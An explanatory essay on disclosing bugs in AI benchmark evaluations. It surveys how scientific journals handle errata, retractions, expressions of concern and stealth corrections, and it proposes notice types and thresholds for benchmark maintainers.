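# Disclosing errors in AI evaluations, with lessons from scientific corrections and retractions

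## What an evaluation bug is, and how science corrects published errors

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether a model has passed each one. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to compare methods, and some developers rely on them when judging whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* links such measurements to decisions under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The post also estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken.

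An evaluation bug is a fault in a benchmark's tasks, answer key, grader, test software or statistical analysis that makes a reported result wrong. When a bug is found, the evaluator that published the scores has to decide what to tell the people who relied on them. AI evaluation appears to have no established standard for this. The nearest precedent is the rules of scientific journals, which have issued errata and retraction notices for decades. Journal editors wrote those rules for papers, however, so applying them to benchmarks is a proposal.

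### From task to published number

In a hypothetical benchmark, an evaluator gives a model 200 bookkeeping tasks, counts 124 passes and reports a score of 62%. A bug could enter at any stage leading to that score.

An evaluation starts with a task, which includes an instruction, the files the model needs, and some definition of success. Suppose the instruction asks for "the March total", and the answer key counts invoices by payment date, which the instruction never mentions. A model that counts by invoice date fails, even though its reading is reasonable. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, in which the instruction named one data file and the reference solution read a different one. The benchmark's creators confirmed this and eleven other defects, even though annotators and subject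 experts had reviewed the tasks several times. Tu and colleagues suspect that people who write tasks become attached to their own solution and stop noticing what they have left unsaid.

Bugs can also occur in the harness, the software that gives the task to the model, supplies its tools and limits, and collects the output. Suppose the bookkeeping model should have thirty minutes per task, but a mistyped setting stops it after three and the evaluator counts the unfinished work as failure. Such faults can affect some models more than others. Engineers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found that under tight memory limits some runs crashed during software installation, before the model had written any solution code, while models that defaulted to a leaner approach could work within the limits. A tight limit is a bug if it contradicts the task, but not if the evaluator chose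 and published it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to inspect a project's history with the program git, in an environment where git isn't installed.

The grader then decides whether the output passes. It may be an answer key, a set of unit tests, a script or a second model acting as judge. Say the bookkeeping grader checks a spreadsheet's column headings and ignores the figures, so that an empty sheet passes. That bug raises scores. Many documented ones lower them:

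- Truong (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describes a grader that marks "4.00" wrong because the key has "4".
- Tu and colleagues found a script that searched for drug names after the instruction had asked for SMILES, a text notation for molecules.
- Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, recounts how researchers at FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, likely to be wrong.
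- OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* covers an audit of 138 coding tasks, 35.5% of which had tests so narrow that they failed working programs. OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the share cannot stand for all 500 tasks in the benchmark.

Some cases are harder to classify. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Whether that is a grader bug depends on what the task was supposed to measure.

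Statistical analysis turns passes and failures into a score. The imaginary evaluator's published rule counts a crashed run as a failure, but its script drops crashed runs. With 20 crashes, the script divides 124 by 180 instead of 200 and returns 69% instead of 62%. A real bug at this stage affected METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It models the chance of success as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, t is the task's length, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting code also contained a penalty on β², which flattened every curve. Strong models pass most of the available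 tasks, and flattening their curves moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR made the penalty negligible in March 2026, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

In the last stage, someone publishes the score. If they paste another model's score into the row, the reader gets a wrong result even though every earlier stage worked.

It is hard to say how often these faults occur. Wang and colleagues ran an AI auditor over 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major issues in 25.7% of them, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Most of these flags are unconfirmed. In a separate check on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, the auditor found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had identified independently, and 58% of its findings matched their list exactly. The list was incomplete, so some of the unmatched findings were also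 real faults. The audit is good evidence that faults are common, but weaker evidence for any particular rate.

### Problems that are not bugs

Sampling noise is the variation that comes from testing on a limited number of tasks. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A pass rate of 62% on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 69%. The bug in the imaginary analysis script moved the score by about as much. Adding tasks would reduce the noise, but the script would still inflate the score.

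METR's case shows that the size of a change doesn't determine whether the original result was a mistake. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so a 20% change is well within them. METR still treated the penalty as a mistake, because it saw no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero. It did not consider its choice of curve a mistake, although reasonable alternatives would lower recent horizons by up to 35%, a bigger change than the bug caused. Medical journals make a similar distinction. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in *Corrections and Version Control*, reserves corrections for errors of fact that should have been recognised at publication, and excludes matters of debate and evolving methods.

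Contamination means that a model has trained on the test tasks or their answers. The score then overstates the model's ability even if the task, harness, grader and analysis all work as designed. Repairing the grader will not help, and identifying the problem requires evidence about how the developer trained the model. Contamination can also be hard to distinguish from noise. When METR left out its public tasks, about 15% of the total, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Contamination could have caused this drop, but METR concluded that it probably reflected the influence of a few tasks on a small test. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and a handful of optimisation tasks accounted for almost all of the model's gain over its predecessor on the public set.

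A deliberate change of version is a separate case, because a harder or broader test does not make an old score wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists results under version 1.0 and under version 1.1, which has a larger task suite. In practice, a new version can also include repairs. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the newer version added longer tasks and also removed flawed ones. Unless an evaluator separates the effects of the two, readers cannot know how much of a changed score reflects repairs. An evaluator that mentions the new version but not the repairs has made a silent correction, which is a change to a published result without a notice.

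### The instruments of scientific correction

Journals have several kinds of notice, which differ mainly in how much of the published result survives.

A **correction**, also called an erratum or corrigendum, reports that part of an article was wrong while the rest remains valid. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) expects a notice that details the changes and cites the original, together with a new, dated version of the article. ICMJE prescribes a correction even for "pervasive errors", in which a coding problem or miscalculation causes inaccuracies throughout a paper, if the direction and implications of the results remain the same.

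An **expression of concern** is an interim warning that a result may be unreliable. Editors use it when they have credible grounds for doubt but too little information to choose between a correction and a retraction. These notices are fairly recent. The US National Library of Medicine adopted the term for indexing in 2004, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*. *Expressions of Concern*, from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, describes them as rarer and less standardised than corrections and retractions. COPE issued separate guidance on them in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that, under this guidance, the editor may later find that no change is needed, publish a correction or retraction, or conclude that nobody can resolve the question,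 in which case the expression of concern can stay in place permanently.

A **retraction** withdraws the journal's backing from the whole article. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) apply it to articles so flawed that their "findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon". The article normally remains available. Taking down the text is a separate, rarer step. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern* (2024) calls this removal and reserves it for situations such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy.

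**Retraction with republication** withdraws the article and publishes a corrected version with an explanation. ICMJE allows it when an honest error has led to a major change in the results, if the underlying science appears valid and the new version passes further review. ICMJE also used to call this "replacement". Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* reports that the committee dropped that word in January 2026, which makes it clearer that the original was retracted.

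The journal's editor normally decides whether to issue a notice. Publishers can investigate and make recommendations, but COPE wants the editor to have the final say on retraction unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. Larger publishers divide the work. At PLOS, according to its *Corrections, Expressions of Concern, and Retractions*, a publication ethics team handles serious cases with the journal editors.

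COPE advises editors on when to retract an article, who should do it, how quickly, and what the notice should contain. NISO, the US-based National Information Standards Organization, covers what happens after a retraction. Its recommended practice describes the labels and machine-readable records that carry an article's status from the publisher to databases, search tools and libraries, so that readers who arrive by any of these routes can see that the article has been retracted. It identifies some practices as troublesome, such as giving a notice and the retracted article the same identifier, or deleting an article's record instead of updating it. Corrections are outside its formal scope, although it suggests that its minimum requirements may be useful for them. NISO's recommendations are voluntary, and ICMJE cannot enforce its own either.

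### Why a retraction does not imply misconduct

The test for retraction is whether readers can rely on the findings. COPE lists honest error and naive mistakes as possible causes alongside misconduct, and says the purpose is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". Its earlier guidance, COPE (2019), gave miscalculation as an example of an honest error that could justify retraction. ICMJE's option of retracting and republishing applies only to unintentional errors, so a retraction is not necessarily a finding of guilt. Judging conduct is largely the responsibility of the author's institution. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* shows that misconduct can also justify retraction when nobody disputes the data, as with plagiarism.

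Retraction still carries a stigma. Social Science Space's *Let's return to retractions being corrective, not punitive* (2024) argues that this stigma is unfair to honest authors and to editors, and calls for an end to "retraction shaming". But readers have reason to suspect misconduct, because papers are also retracted for fraud. COPE's chair told Retraction Watch that the main reason for the 2025 revision was systematic abuse of peer review, including by paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers. An evaluator that withdraws a score and labels it only "retracted" would leave readers unsure whether the cause was an honest error or fraud.

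### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Much of how journals handle errors also applies to AI evaluations. A benchmark score, like a finding in a paper, is a public claim that other people build on, and it can be wrong even if nobody acted badly. Many evaluation bugs fit almost exactly what the ICMJE calls a pervasive error, a coding fault that affects all the results.

Benchmarks differ from scientific papers first in how they are reused. A paper reports its experiment once, whereas a benchmark produces new scores each time someone tests another model. One faulty answer key can affect scores published by dozens of groups, some of them unknown to the maintainer, and it can affect some scores more than others. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, are invalid, and Truong and colleagues report that revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest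 to second-highest. A notice that gave only the average change in score would not have shown this change in rank.

Benchmarks are also easier to repair than most experiments. An evaluator can fix a grader and apply it to saved outputs, or have the model attempt the repaired tasks again. Gabor proposes small bug-fix releases, as in software, with reruns limited to the tasks that changed. A benchmark maintainer objected that developers withdraw old models, that complex agent tests are slow to rerun, and that a constantly changing test is much less useful for comparing results over time. The objection is strong for old models but weaker for analysis bugs, which the evaluator can correct using only its stored results.

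Evaluators keep tasks private so that developers cannot train on them; roughly 85% of METR's tasks are private. A journal can print the faulty sentence next to the corrected one, but an evaluator that did the same with a private task could spoil it for future use. If the evaluator withholds the task, outsiders have to take its account of the error largely on trust.

The hardest difference to work around is that AI evaluators often combine roles that journals separate. Under ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), editors have authority over content and timing, journal owners should not interfere, and editors with a conflict of interest should step aside. METR assembles its task suite, runs the models, analyses and publishes the results, and corrects them. OpenAI's position is even more awkward because it helped produce SWE-bench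 Verified, competed on it with its own models, and later audited it and stopped using it. COPE treats a conflicted editor as the exception, and a journal can hand the case to someone else, but most evaluators have no one else to hand it to.

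## What studies of errata and retraction notices have found

COPE published its first retraction guidelines in 2009. Since then, researchers have collected retraction notices and errata, in one case almost 13,000 of them, and scored them on how well they inform readers. Many score badly, even though journals have editors, publishers and written guidance to help. An AI evaluator writing its first notice may have none of these, so it is likely to leave out the same kinds of information.

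### Notices without a reason

Decullier, Huot and colleagues (2013), in *Visibility of retractions*, looked up every retraction that Medline, an index of medical journals, recorded for 2008. They could read the notices for 235 retractions, and 21 of these (9%) gave no reason. Some said only that the journal was retracting the article. Others added that the authors had asked for the retraction, or that it was "consistent with the publisher policy on article withdrawal". The researchers could not obtain notices for another nine retractions, even by paying.

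Other estimates vary widely. Vuong (2020), in *Retractions*, found adequate reasons for 91% of 2,046 retractions, which agrees with the Medline figure. Fu (2024), in *Empirical insights into global retraction notices*, studied the largest sample and found that 98% of 12,917 notices from 1983 to 2022 mentioned a reason. Bilbrey, O'Dell and Creamer (2014), in *A Novel Rubric for Rating the Quality of Retraction Notices*, studied 171 retracted articles from 15 journals and could not determine the reason in 22% of cases. Much of that result comes from the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, which published 48 of the articles and often printed only "This article has been retracted by the Publisher." Its publisher later hired a manager of publication ethics, and the notices became more detailed.

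So most notices now give some reason, but the reason can still be useless. Bilbrey and colleagues mention a retraction in an allergy journal that cited "unintentional errors in the analysis of the data presented". Retraction Watch had to email one of the paper's collaborators to learn more. To capture such differences, Bilbrey and colleagues built a four-point scale from COPE's guidelines:

- **0:** the reader cannot tell why the article was retracted.
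- **1:** the reader can infer the reason, but the notice does not state it clearly.
- **2:** the notice states the reason clearly, but does not explain how the problem affects the rest of the article.
- **3:** the notice states the reason and explains whether and how the problem affects the whole article.

In the higher-impact journals, 32% of notices scored 3 and 29% scored 0. In the lower-impact journals, only 16% scored 3 and 71% scored 2. The difference between a 2 and a 3 matters a great deal for a benchmark. A notice saying "The grader rejected correct answers" would score 2, but someone who chose a model for its benchmark score also needs to know whether the fault affected one category of tasks or the whole ranking.

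Ratings on the scale depend somewhat on who applies it. One of its two designers gave significantly lower ratings than the third rater, who had not helped to write it. The three settled their differences by discussion. Notices from journals scored higher than notices from authors, who had issued 80% of the retractions. The study does not establish why, but it gives evaluators, who will usually be writing about their own mistakes, some reason to have someone outside the responsible team read a draft.

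Some of the vagueness is deliberate. COPE's 2009 guidelines asked journals to state the reason for a retraction without defaming anyone. *Correcting the literature: Improvement trends seen in contents of retraction notices* (Decullier and Maisonneuve, 2018) reports that lawyers write or proofread large publishers' notices, and that these notices do not follow an open standard form. One such form, COPE's *Standard retraction form*, has tick boxes for the reason, the people retracting the article and any earlier errata, with space for free text, but the paper mentions only small journals as occasional users. None of these studies measured how much vagueness lawyers cause. An evaluator correcting its own answer key has less excuse for vagueness because it has nobody to defame, but it does face legal risk if its notice blames a contractor for bad tasks or suggests that a developer trained on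 the test.

### Who asked for the retraction, and was anyone at fault?

Vuong found that 53% of notices did not disclose who had initiated the retraction. Authors alone had initiated 15%, and editors and authors had agreed on another 11%. Fu, however, reports that about 93% of notices name the person or body that requested the retraction. The figures differ largely because Fu counted any notice with a phrase such as "retracted by", which identifies who made the decision but not necessarily who first raised the problem.

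The person who reports an evaluation bug can easily be someone other than the maintainer who withdraws the score. The report may have come from an outside user, the maintainer's own staff, or a company whose model had scored badly. If it came from such a company, readers may want to know whether anyone looked for faults that had helped that company's model, but they won't know to ask if the notice names only the maintainer. Vuong is concerned instead that leaving out who initiated a retraction denies credit to authors who report their own mistakes.

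Notices are also a poor guide to whether the cause was error or misconduct. Bilbrey and colleagues relied only on the wording of the notices and attributed 62% of retractions to error and 16% to fraud, with the rest unclear. They contrast this with a 2012 study by Fang, Steen and Casadevall, who also consulted other sources and attributed 21% to error and 67% to misconduct. Definitions explain part of the difference, because Bilbrey and colleagues counted plagiarism as error, while Fang and colleagues counted plagiarism and duplicate publication as misconduct. But fraud alone made up 43% of the retractions in the 2012 study. Because the two samples were different, the comparison can't show exactly how much misconduct was missing from the notices. Another study cited by Bilbrey and colleagues found that when misconduct had contributed to a retraction, only 41.2% of notices named ethics as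 a problem.

Careful readers can classify the same notices differently. Decullier and Maisonneuve attributed 26% of the notices in their sample from 2016 to fraud and the same share to mistakes. Without the image manipulation cases, fraud would have accounted for 9%.

If journals describe some frauds as errors, the word "error" does little to reassure readers, even when the mistake was honest. An evaluator can reassure them more by describing the fault so that others can check it, for example by publishing the faulty line of the scoring script next to the corrected one.

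### The rest of the notice

Journals less often explain in their notices how they reached the decision and what will happen next. In Fu's sample, 32% of notices mentioned contact between editor and authors, 27% cited a policy, and 25% reported an investigation. Only 10% described what the journal would do after the retraction, such as keeping the article online with a watermark or replacing it with a new version. In a notice about a benchmark score, this part would tell readers whether to expect a corrected score.

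Some notices do not identify the article properly. Fu found that 78% gave the title, the full citation or an identifier. *Research misconduct in health and life sciences research*, a review of retractions from Brazilian institutions, found a proper citation in 33% of notices. An evaluator could easily make a similar mistake by naming a benchmark without saying which version or which models' scores the notice covers.

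Retraction notices can also be unlabeled or mislabeled. *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns* followed 88 articles that journals should have retracted. Nine never received a notice. Of the other 79 notices, 55 were clearly labeled "Retraction", 22 from a single journal had no label, one was called "Statement" and one "Erratum". Someone scanning a list of notices would take the "Erratum" for a minor correction. Only five retractions met all the study's criteria, and all five were in the same journal.

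*Identification of retracted publications and completeness of retraction notices in public health* (Bakker, Reardon and colleagues, 2024) assessed the notices for 441 retracted publications against criteria from COPE and Retraction Watch, and found that none met all of them. *Consistency and Completeness of Retractions in Public Health Research on COVID-19*, which gives the number of criteria as 17, compares the 47 publications about COVID-19 in that sample with the other 394. Journals retracted the COVID-19 articles much sooner after publication, at a median of 120 days against 326, and the completeness scores showed no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for an evaluator worried that a quick notice will be a poor one. However, with only 47 COVID-19 cases, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. The times were also measured from publication, so they don't show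 how fast anyone wrote the notice once the problem was known.

The finding that no notice met all 17 criteria may also make the notices sound worse than they are, because a notice that lacks one minor item fails along with one that says nothing useful. Fu, who gave ten criteria equal weight, concedes that omitting the reason is more serious than omitting who investigated. *Taking it back* (Shi, Bier and colleagues, 2025), the newest attempt at a scale, uses seven criteria to judge whether notices are accessible, informative and transparent. Shi and colleagues applied the scale to 768 notices from Springer and Wiley, and point out that journals still have no standard format to follow.

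All these scales measure whether a notice contains certain items. None of the studies tested whether readers could work out from a notice which findings to stop using. Bilbrey's top grade comes closest, because it requires a notice to say how far the problem reaches. A completed checklist therefore doesn't prove that an evaluator's users have understood the notice.

Medicine and biology also dominate the evidence. Medline is a biomedical index, Bakker and colleagues studied public health, and only 12 of the 171 articles in Bilbrey's sample came from physics journals. Fu's sample is broader, drawing on the science, social science and humanities indexes of the Web of Science, but it still consists of journal notices. The exact percentages should not be applied to benchmarks, where people publish corrections in blog posts, release notes and code repositories.

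### Whether notices have improved since COPE's guidance

Retraction notices have improved, most clearly in giving a reason. Decullier and Maisonneuve repeated the 2008 study with the same method on retractions from March to June 2016. Only 1 of 123 notices gave no reason, compared with 21 of 235 in the earlier study. The share of retracted articles that visibly mentioned the retraction also rose, from 60% to 81%. Four months is a short period, but the drop in missing reasons is too large to attribute to chance.

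Fu's longer series shows the same trend. The average score stayed around 4.5 out of ten from 1995 to 2006 and around 5.0 from 2007 to 2017, then rose to about 6.5 by 2022. Two of the ten points come from software that rates how emotional and subjective the wording is, a method Fu thinks needs improvement. The rise doesn't depend on those two points, because the scores for naming the initiator, reporting an investigation, citing a policy and identifying the article all went up.

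Bilbrey and colleagues, however, found that notices from 2009 to 2011, the first years after COPE's guidelines, scored lower than those from most earlier periods. They thought this unsurprising, since the guidelines had had only about a year to take effect and many editors had not heard of them. In a survey they cite, 36% of editors knew of the guidelines and 17% used them.

It is less clear that COPE's 2009 guidelines caused the later improvement. The first rise in Fu's series came before the guidelines, and the larger one began nine years after them. None of the studies compared journals that adopted the guidelines with journals that did not. Retraction Watch began reporting on badly written notices in 2010, and this public criticism may also have helped. A published standard for AI evaluation errors might therefore change little at first unless someone also checked the notices and criticized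 the bad ones.

### How many errata report an error that matters

An erratum corrects an article without retracting it. Errata often fix small errors such as a misspelled name, but some fix serious errors that readers may not expect. Hauptman, Armbrecht and colleagues (2014), in *Errata in Medical Publications*, examined errata from 20 journals of general medicine and cardiology over 18 months, covering 557 articles. In 24.2% of those articles, at least one error was major, meaning that it materially altered how a reader would interpret the data. The Hospitalist's *Journals may fail to correct major errors in articles* (2014) describes one example from the study, a paper on depression that reported new cases in 15.8% of women when the true figure was 1.58%.

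Farrah and Rabb (2019), in *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, took 40 drug-related systematic reviews, which pool the results of earlier trials, and searched for errata to the 127 articles they included. Nearly one article in five had an erratum. The 26 errata described 38 errors. Six errors were major, meaning that they affected the main outcome and so the study's conclusions. In one, the article had reported a significant improvement at a certain dose when the improvement was not significant. Twenty were minor, such as a p-value of 0.0001 that should have been 0.001, which changed a result but not the conclusion. The remaining twelve were trivial.

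Farrah and Rabb also summarise two earlier studies, one by Molckovsky and colleagues on oncology journals and one by Royle and Waugh on 100 randomised trials with errata. Outside medicine, Margalida and Colomer (2016) randomly sampled corrections from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* between 1993 and 2014 and graded the 1,428 that concerned articles (*Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality*).

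| Study | What was counted | Share judged serious | Time to correction, serious errors against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauptman and colleagues | 557 articles with errata | 24.2% of articles | not reported |
| Margalida and Colomer | 1,428 errors | 17.6% of errors | mean 468 days against 186 (mild) and 199 (moderate) |
| Farrah and Rabb | 38 errors | 15.8% of errors | mean 333 days against 175 |
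| Royle and Waugh | errata to 100 trials | 15% of errata | mean 7.1 months against 2.9 |
| Molckovsky and colleagues | 190 errors | 14% of errors | median 8.3 months against 3.5 |

The first figure is higher partly because it is a share of articles rather than of errors. The errata in Hauptman's sample reported 2.4 errors each on average. If every article had exactly 2.4 errors and each error had the same chance q of being major, the share of articles with at least one major error would be 1 − (1 − q)^2.4. Setting this equal to 24.2% gives q of about 11%. This crude model suggests that the medical studies' results differ less than they appear to.

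The studies also define serious errors differently. Of the 15% of errata counted as serious in Royle and Waugh's study, only a third could have changed the result of a meta-analysis. The others affected only how to read the individual trial. *Does haste make waste?*, a study of COVID-19 treatments, found one serious error in 19 errata, many of which dealt with undisclosed conflicts of interest or wrongly listed authors. A reasonable estimate is that around one in six published corrections involves a serious error, though the share varies a good deal by field and definition.

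Published corrections are a selected group, though, because somebody has to notice an error, report it and persuade the journal to act. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes a survey by Molckovsky and colleagues in which 59% of oncologists had noticed errors in cancer publications and only 13% had reported one. Serious errors would be over-represented in errata if people mainly report those, but under-represented if authors resist corrections that damage their conclusions. The studies cannot show which effect is stronger.

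All four studies that compared delays found that serious errors took longer to correct, roughly twice as long or more. Margalida and Colomer suggest that serious errors are harder to find and confirm. Authors may also be more reluctant to correct serious errors because they have more to lose, though Margalida and Colomer mention reluctance only to explain why corrections of all kinds had become slower over the years. The two causes cannot be separated in these studies because the delays were measured from the article's publication, not from the error's discovery. An evaluator could easily separate them in its own case by stating in the notice when it published the faulty score and when it first learned of the fault.

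The number of errata is a bad measure of how careful a journal is. Hauptman and colleagues found that journals with a higher impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal, issued many more errata per article (a rank correlation of 0.869). Margalida and Colomer found no such relation across 16 journals from several disciplines. They add that a journal with few errata might be unwilling to admit errors. Comparisons of AI evaluators by how many bugs they have disclosed need the same caution.

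### Errata that readers cannot find

Farrah and Rabb searched for their 26 errata in four databases that reviewers of medical research commonly use. Embase and Scopus had the most, with 19 each. Six errata were in none of the four and turned up only on the publishers' websites. Those six described two of the study's six major errors. One of these errata appeared in several databases as a letter, but it was not marked as containing a correction.

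Publishers had corrected the online version of 14 of the 24 articles. Nine still had the wrong text, although their web pages linked to the erratum. Farrah and Rabb couldn't tell whether the last article had been corrected, because the erratum did not say clearly what had been wrong. Hauptman and colleagues found that for 51.0% of errata, either the journal had not corrected the article or the erratum did not specify whether it had.

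A third of the oncologists in Molckovsky's survey said they did not read errata. That may be sensible if most errata are trivial and their titles don't show which ones aren't. Farrah and Rabb therefore ask journals to stop using one-word titles such as "Erratum", to flag major errors, and to print the original text beside the corrected text. They advise against saying only that "changes were made".

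Their advice rests on experience and a small sample, and none of these studies tested whether a better title brings more readers. Following it would take an evaluator almost no effort. With a title like "Correction to the March leaderboard: three models change rank" instead of "Benchmark update", a busy reader could tell whether to open the notice.

### Changes without any notice

Readers can search for an erratum, but not for a correction made without a notice. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) documented 131 articles, published between 2005 and 2024, that publishers had altered without a correction note or any other sign. Aquarius had come across identical images while reading about animal experiments on brain haemorrhage, according to Radboudumc's *Study shows stealth corrections in scientific articles* (2025).

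Proving a silent correction requires copies of the article from before and after the change. Aquarius and colleagues found some cases themselves and took others from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and from the social media accounts of "sleuths", people who hunt for errors and fraud in their spare time. This method cannot show how common silent corrections are. Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024) reports that 76 of the 131 articles came from one journal, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*. That count may reflect an unusual journal, or one that the sleuths had examined unusually closely.

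*Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, February 2026) added 32 cases of stealth correction, found partly by searching PubPeer for phrases such as "no erratum". Eight changed the article's content, such as its figures, data or text. Nineteen changed the record of the editorial process, four changed additional information such as ethics or funding statements, and one changed author details.

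The content changes are the most worrying. In three Elsevier articles, someone had replaced an image, although the publisher had stated that it does not correct articles without a formal notice. Elsevier retracted all three articles between four and twelve months after readers spotted the change. Until then, the articles showed the new image with no warning. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) issued notices of concern about three sets of conference papers with compromised peer review and urged people not to cite them. But it also removed references from the introductions to the proceedings and heavily altered the text of one introduction, without disclosing either change.

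All nineteen changes to the editorial record were in journals published by MDPI. In sixteen of them, MDPI moved articles from special issues to ordinary sections of the journal. The editor of the special issue was also an author of each article. The Directory of Open Access Journals can delist a journal if such articles make up more than 25% of a special issue, and Aquarius and colleagues conclude that MDPI moved the articles to lower that percentage. MDPI denied that taking an article off a special issue's web page counts as a stealth correction. Aquarius and colleagues call it encouraging that they have found no recent cases of the practice.

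The percentage that other people relied on changed, though MDPI's defence has some merit because the text of the articles stayed the same. A benchmark maintainer could similarly raise every model's score on the main set, without changing any task, by moving difficult tasks to an "experimental" set.

Aquarius and colleagues want publishers to log every change publicly and automatically, to make silent corrections impossible. They also want clear definitions of the types of correction, because publishers do not agree on when a change needs a notice. A benchmark in a public code repository already has such a log for its tasks and grader. The log would show that someone edited an answer key on a given day, but a reader of a six-month-old leaderboard would not learn from it that the edit had made one of the leaderboard's scores wrong.

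## Choosing the kind of notice and when to publish it

Suppose the maintainer of the imaginary bookkeeping benchmark learns that six of its 200 tasks have wrong answer keys. The maintainer could fix the keys and log the change, publish a correction, warn readers that the scores are in doubt, or withdraw the scores. The procedure and thresholds below are a proposal based largely on the journals' distinctions.

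### From a report to a notice

The evaluator should first check whether any published number changes. Some faults don't affect scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-check of Humanity's Last Exam, uses 19 categories of defect: five concern the question, ten the written rationale for the answer, and four the answer itself. Models are graded on the final answer, so a bad rationale beside a correct answer doesn't change any score, and a dated line in the benchmark's changelog is enough. If a published number does change, the evaluator should publish a correction.

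The next question is whether the error changes a ranking or conclusion. The evaluator can sometimes rule this out before rescoring. If a share f of the tasks is faulty and every task stays in the test, regrading can move one model's score by at most f and the gap between two models by at most 2f. The gap moves by 2f only if the leader passed every faulty task, its rival failed them all, and regrading reverses all of those results. With six faulty tasks in 200, f is 3%, so regrading can't reverse a lead of more than six percentage points. If the fault could only reject correct answers, scores can only rise, so regrading can't reverse a lead of more than three points.

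If fixing an error changes a model's rank, the evaluator should publish a correction that mentions the change in its title. An error that overturns a conclusion is more serious. Science Editor's workflow, which is based on COPE's guidance but is not an official COPE document, limits corrections to small errors that leave the conclusions intact. If an evaluator announced that one model was the best at bookkeeping and the repaired test ranks another first, the evaluator should retract the result and publish the new one, as ICMJE allows for honest errors.

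Sometimes no trustworthy result remains, for instance when a harness stopped models at random and the developer has since withdrawn them, so they can't be retested. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* lists inappropriate methodology as a possible reason for retraction. According to Science Editor's summary, COPE's retraction criteria also cover a review whose conclusions rely on content that someone else has corrected or retracted. An index that averages scores from several benchmarks is in much the same position when one of them fails.

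If the evaluator cannot yet answer these questions, the right notice is an expression of concern. According to Retraction Watch, COPE's 2025 guidance recommends publishing one if resolving a credible concern will take "some time (eg several months)". Science Editor's examples include cases where authors cannot immediately supply information and cases where data that existed at publication no longer exist. An evaluator that deleted its models' outputs could easily be in the second situation, and might then have to leave the expression of concern in place permanently.

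| What the evaluator knows | Proposed notice |
|---|---|
| No published number changes | Changelog entry |
| A number changes, but rankings and conclusions stand | Correction |
| A ranking changes, but the main conclusion stands | Correction with the new ranking in its title |
| The main conclusion fails, and a sound new result exists | Retraction with republication |
| No trustworthy result remains | Retraction |
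| The doubt is credible, and the answer is unknown | Expression of concern |
| The benchmark is no longer fit for future use | Retirement, in addition to any notice about old scores |

### Where to set the thresholds

Evaluators should publish a correction whenever an error changes the figure as published. If a leaderboard shows whole percentages and a score moves from 62.1% to 62.3%, a changelog entry is enough. A conclusion changes when a claim the evaluator made in words is no longer true, or when a score crosses a threshold that someone uses for decisions, such as one in a developer's safety policy, where a single point can matter a great deal. Retraction is right when the uncertainty from the faulty tasks is larger than the differences the score is supposed to show.

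Part of a benchmark can meet the standard for retraction even if the rest does not. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025), a proposal for retiring benchmarks, cites an audit of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The auditors found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed and estimated a rate of 6.49% for the whole test. A virology score from that test means very little, so the maintainer should retract it. The overall score probably needs only a correction, unless someone has used it to distinguish between models that score a few points apart.

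A low threshold for corrections is useful because it leaves little to the evaluator's judgement. Evaluators often have an interest in the outcome, and one that is allowed to stay silent about "immaterial" changes will be tempted to judge its own errors immaterial. It also cannot know how others use its numbers. A half-point change that is unimportant on the leaderboard could alter someone's calculation of a trend.

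However, readers who see frequent small notices may start to ignore all of them. Oncologists already skip many errata, most of which are minor. Sampling noise on 200 tasks is several points wide, so a formal announcement of a 0.5-point change also makes the test seem more precise than it is. A maintainer who has to write a formal notice for each repaired task may stop looking for faulty ones.

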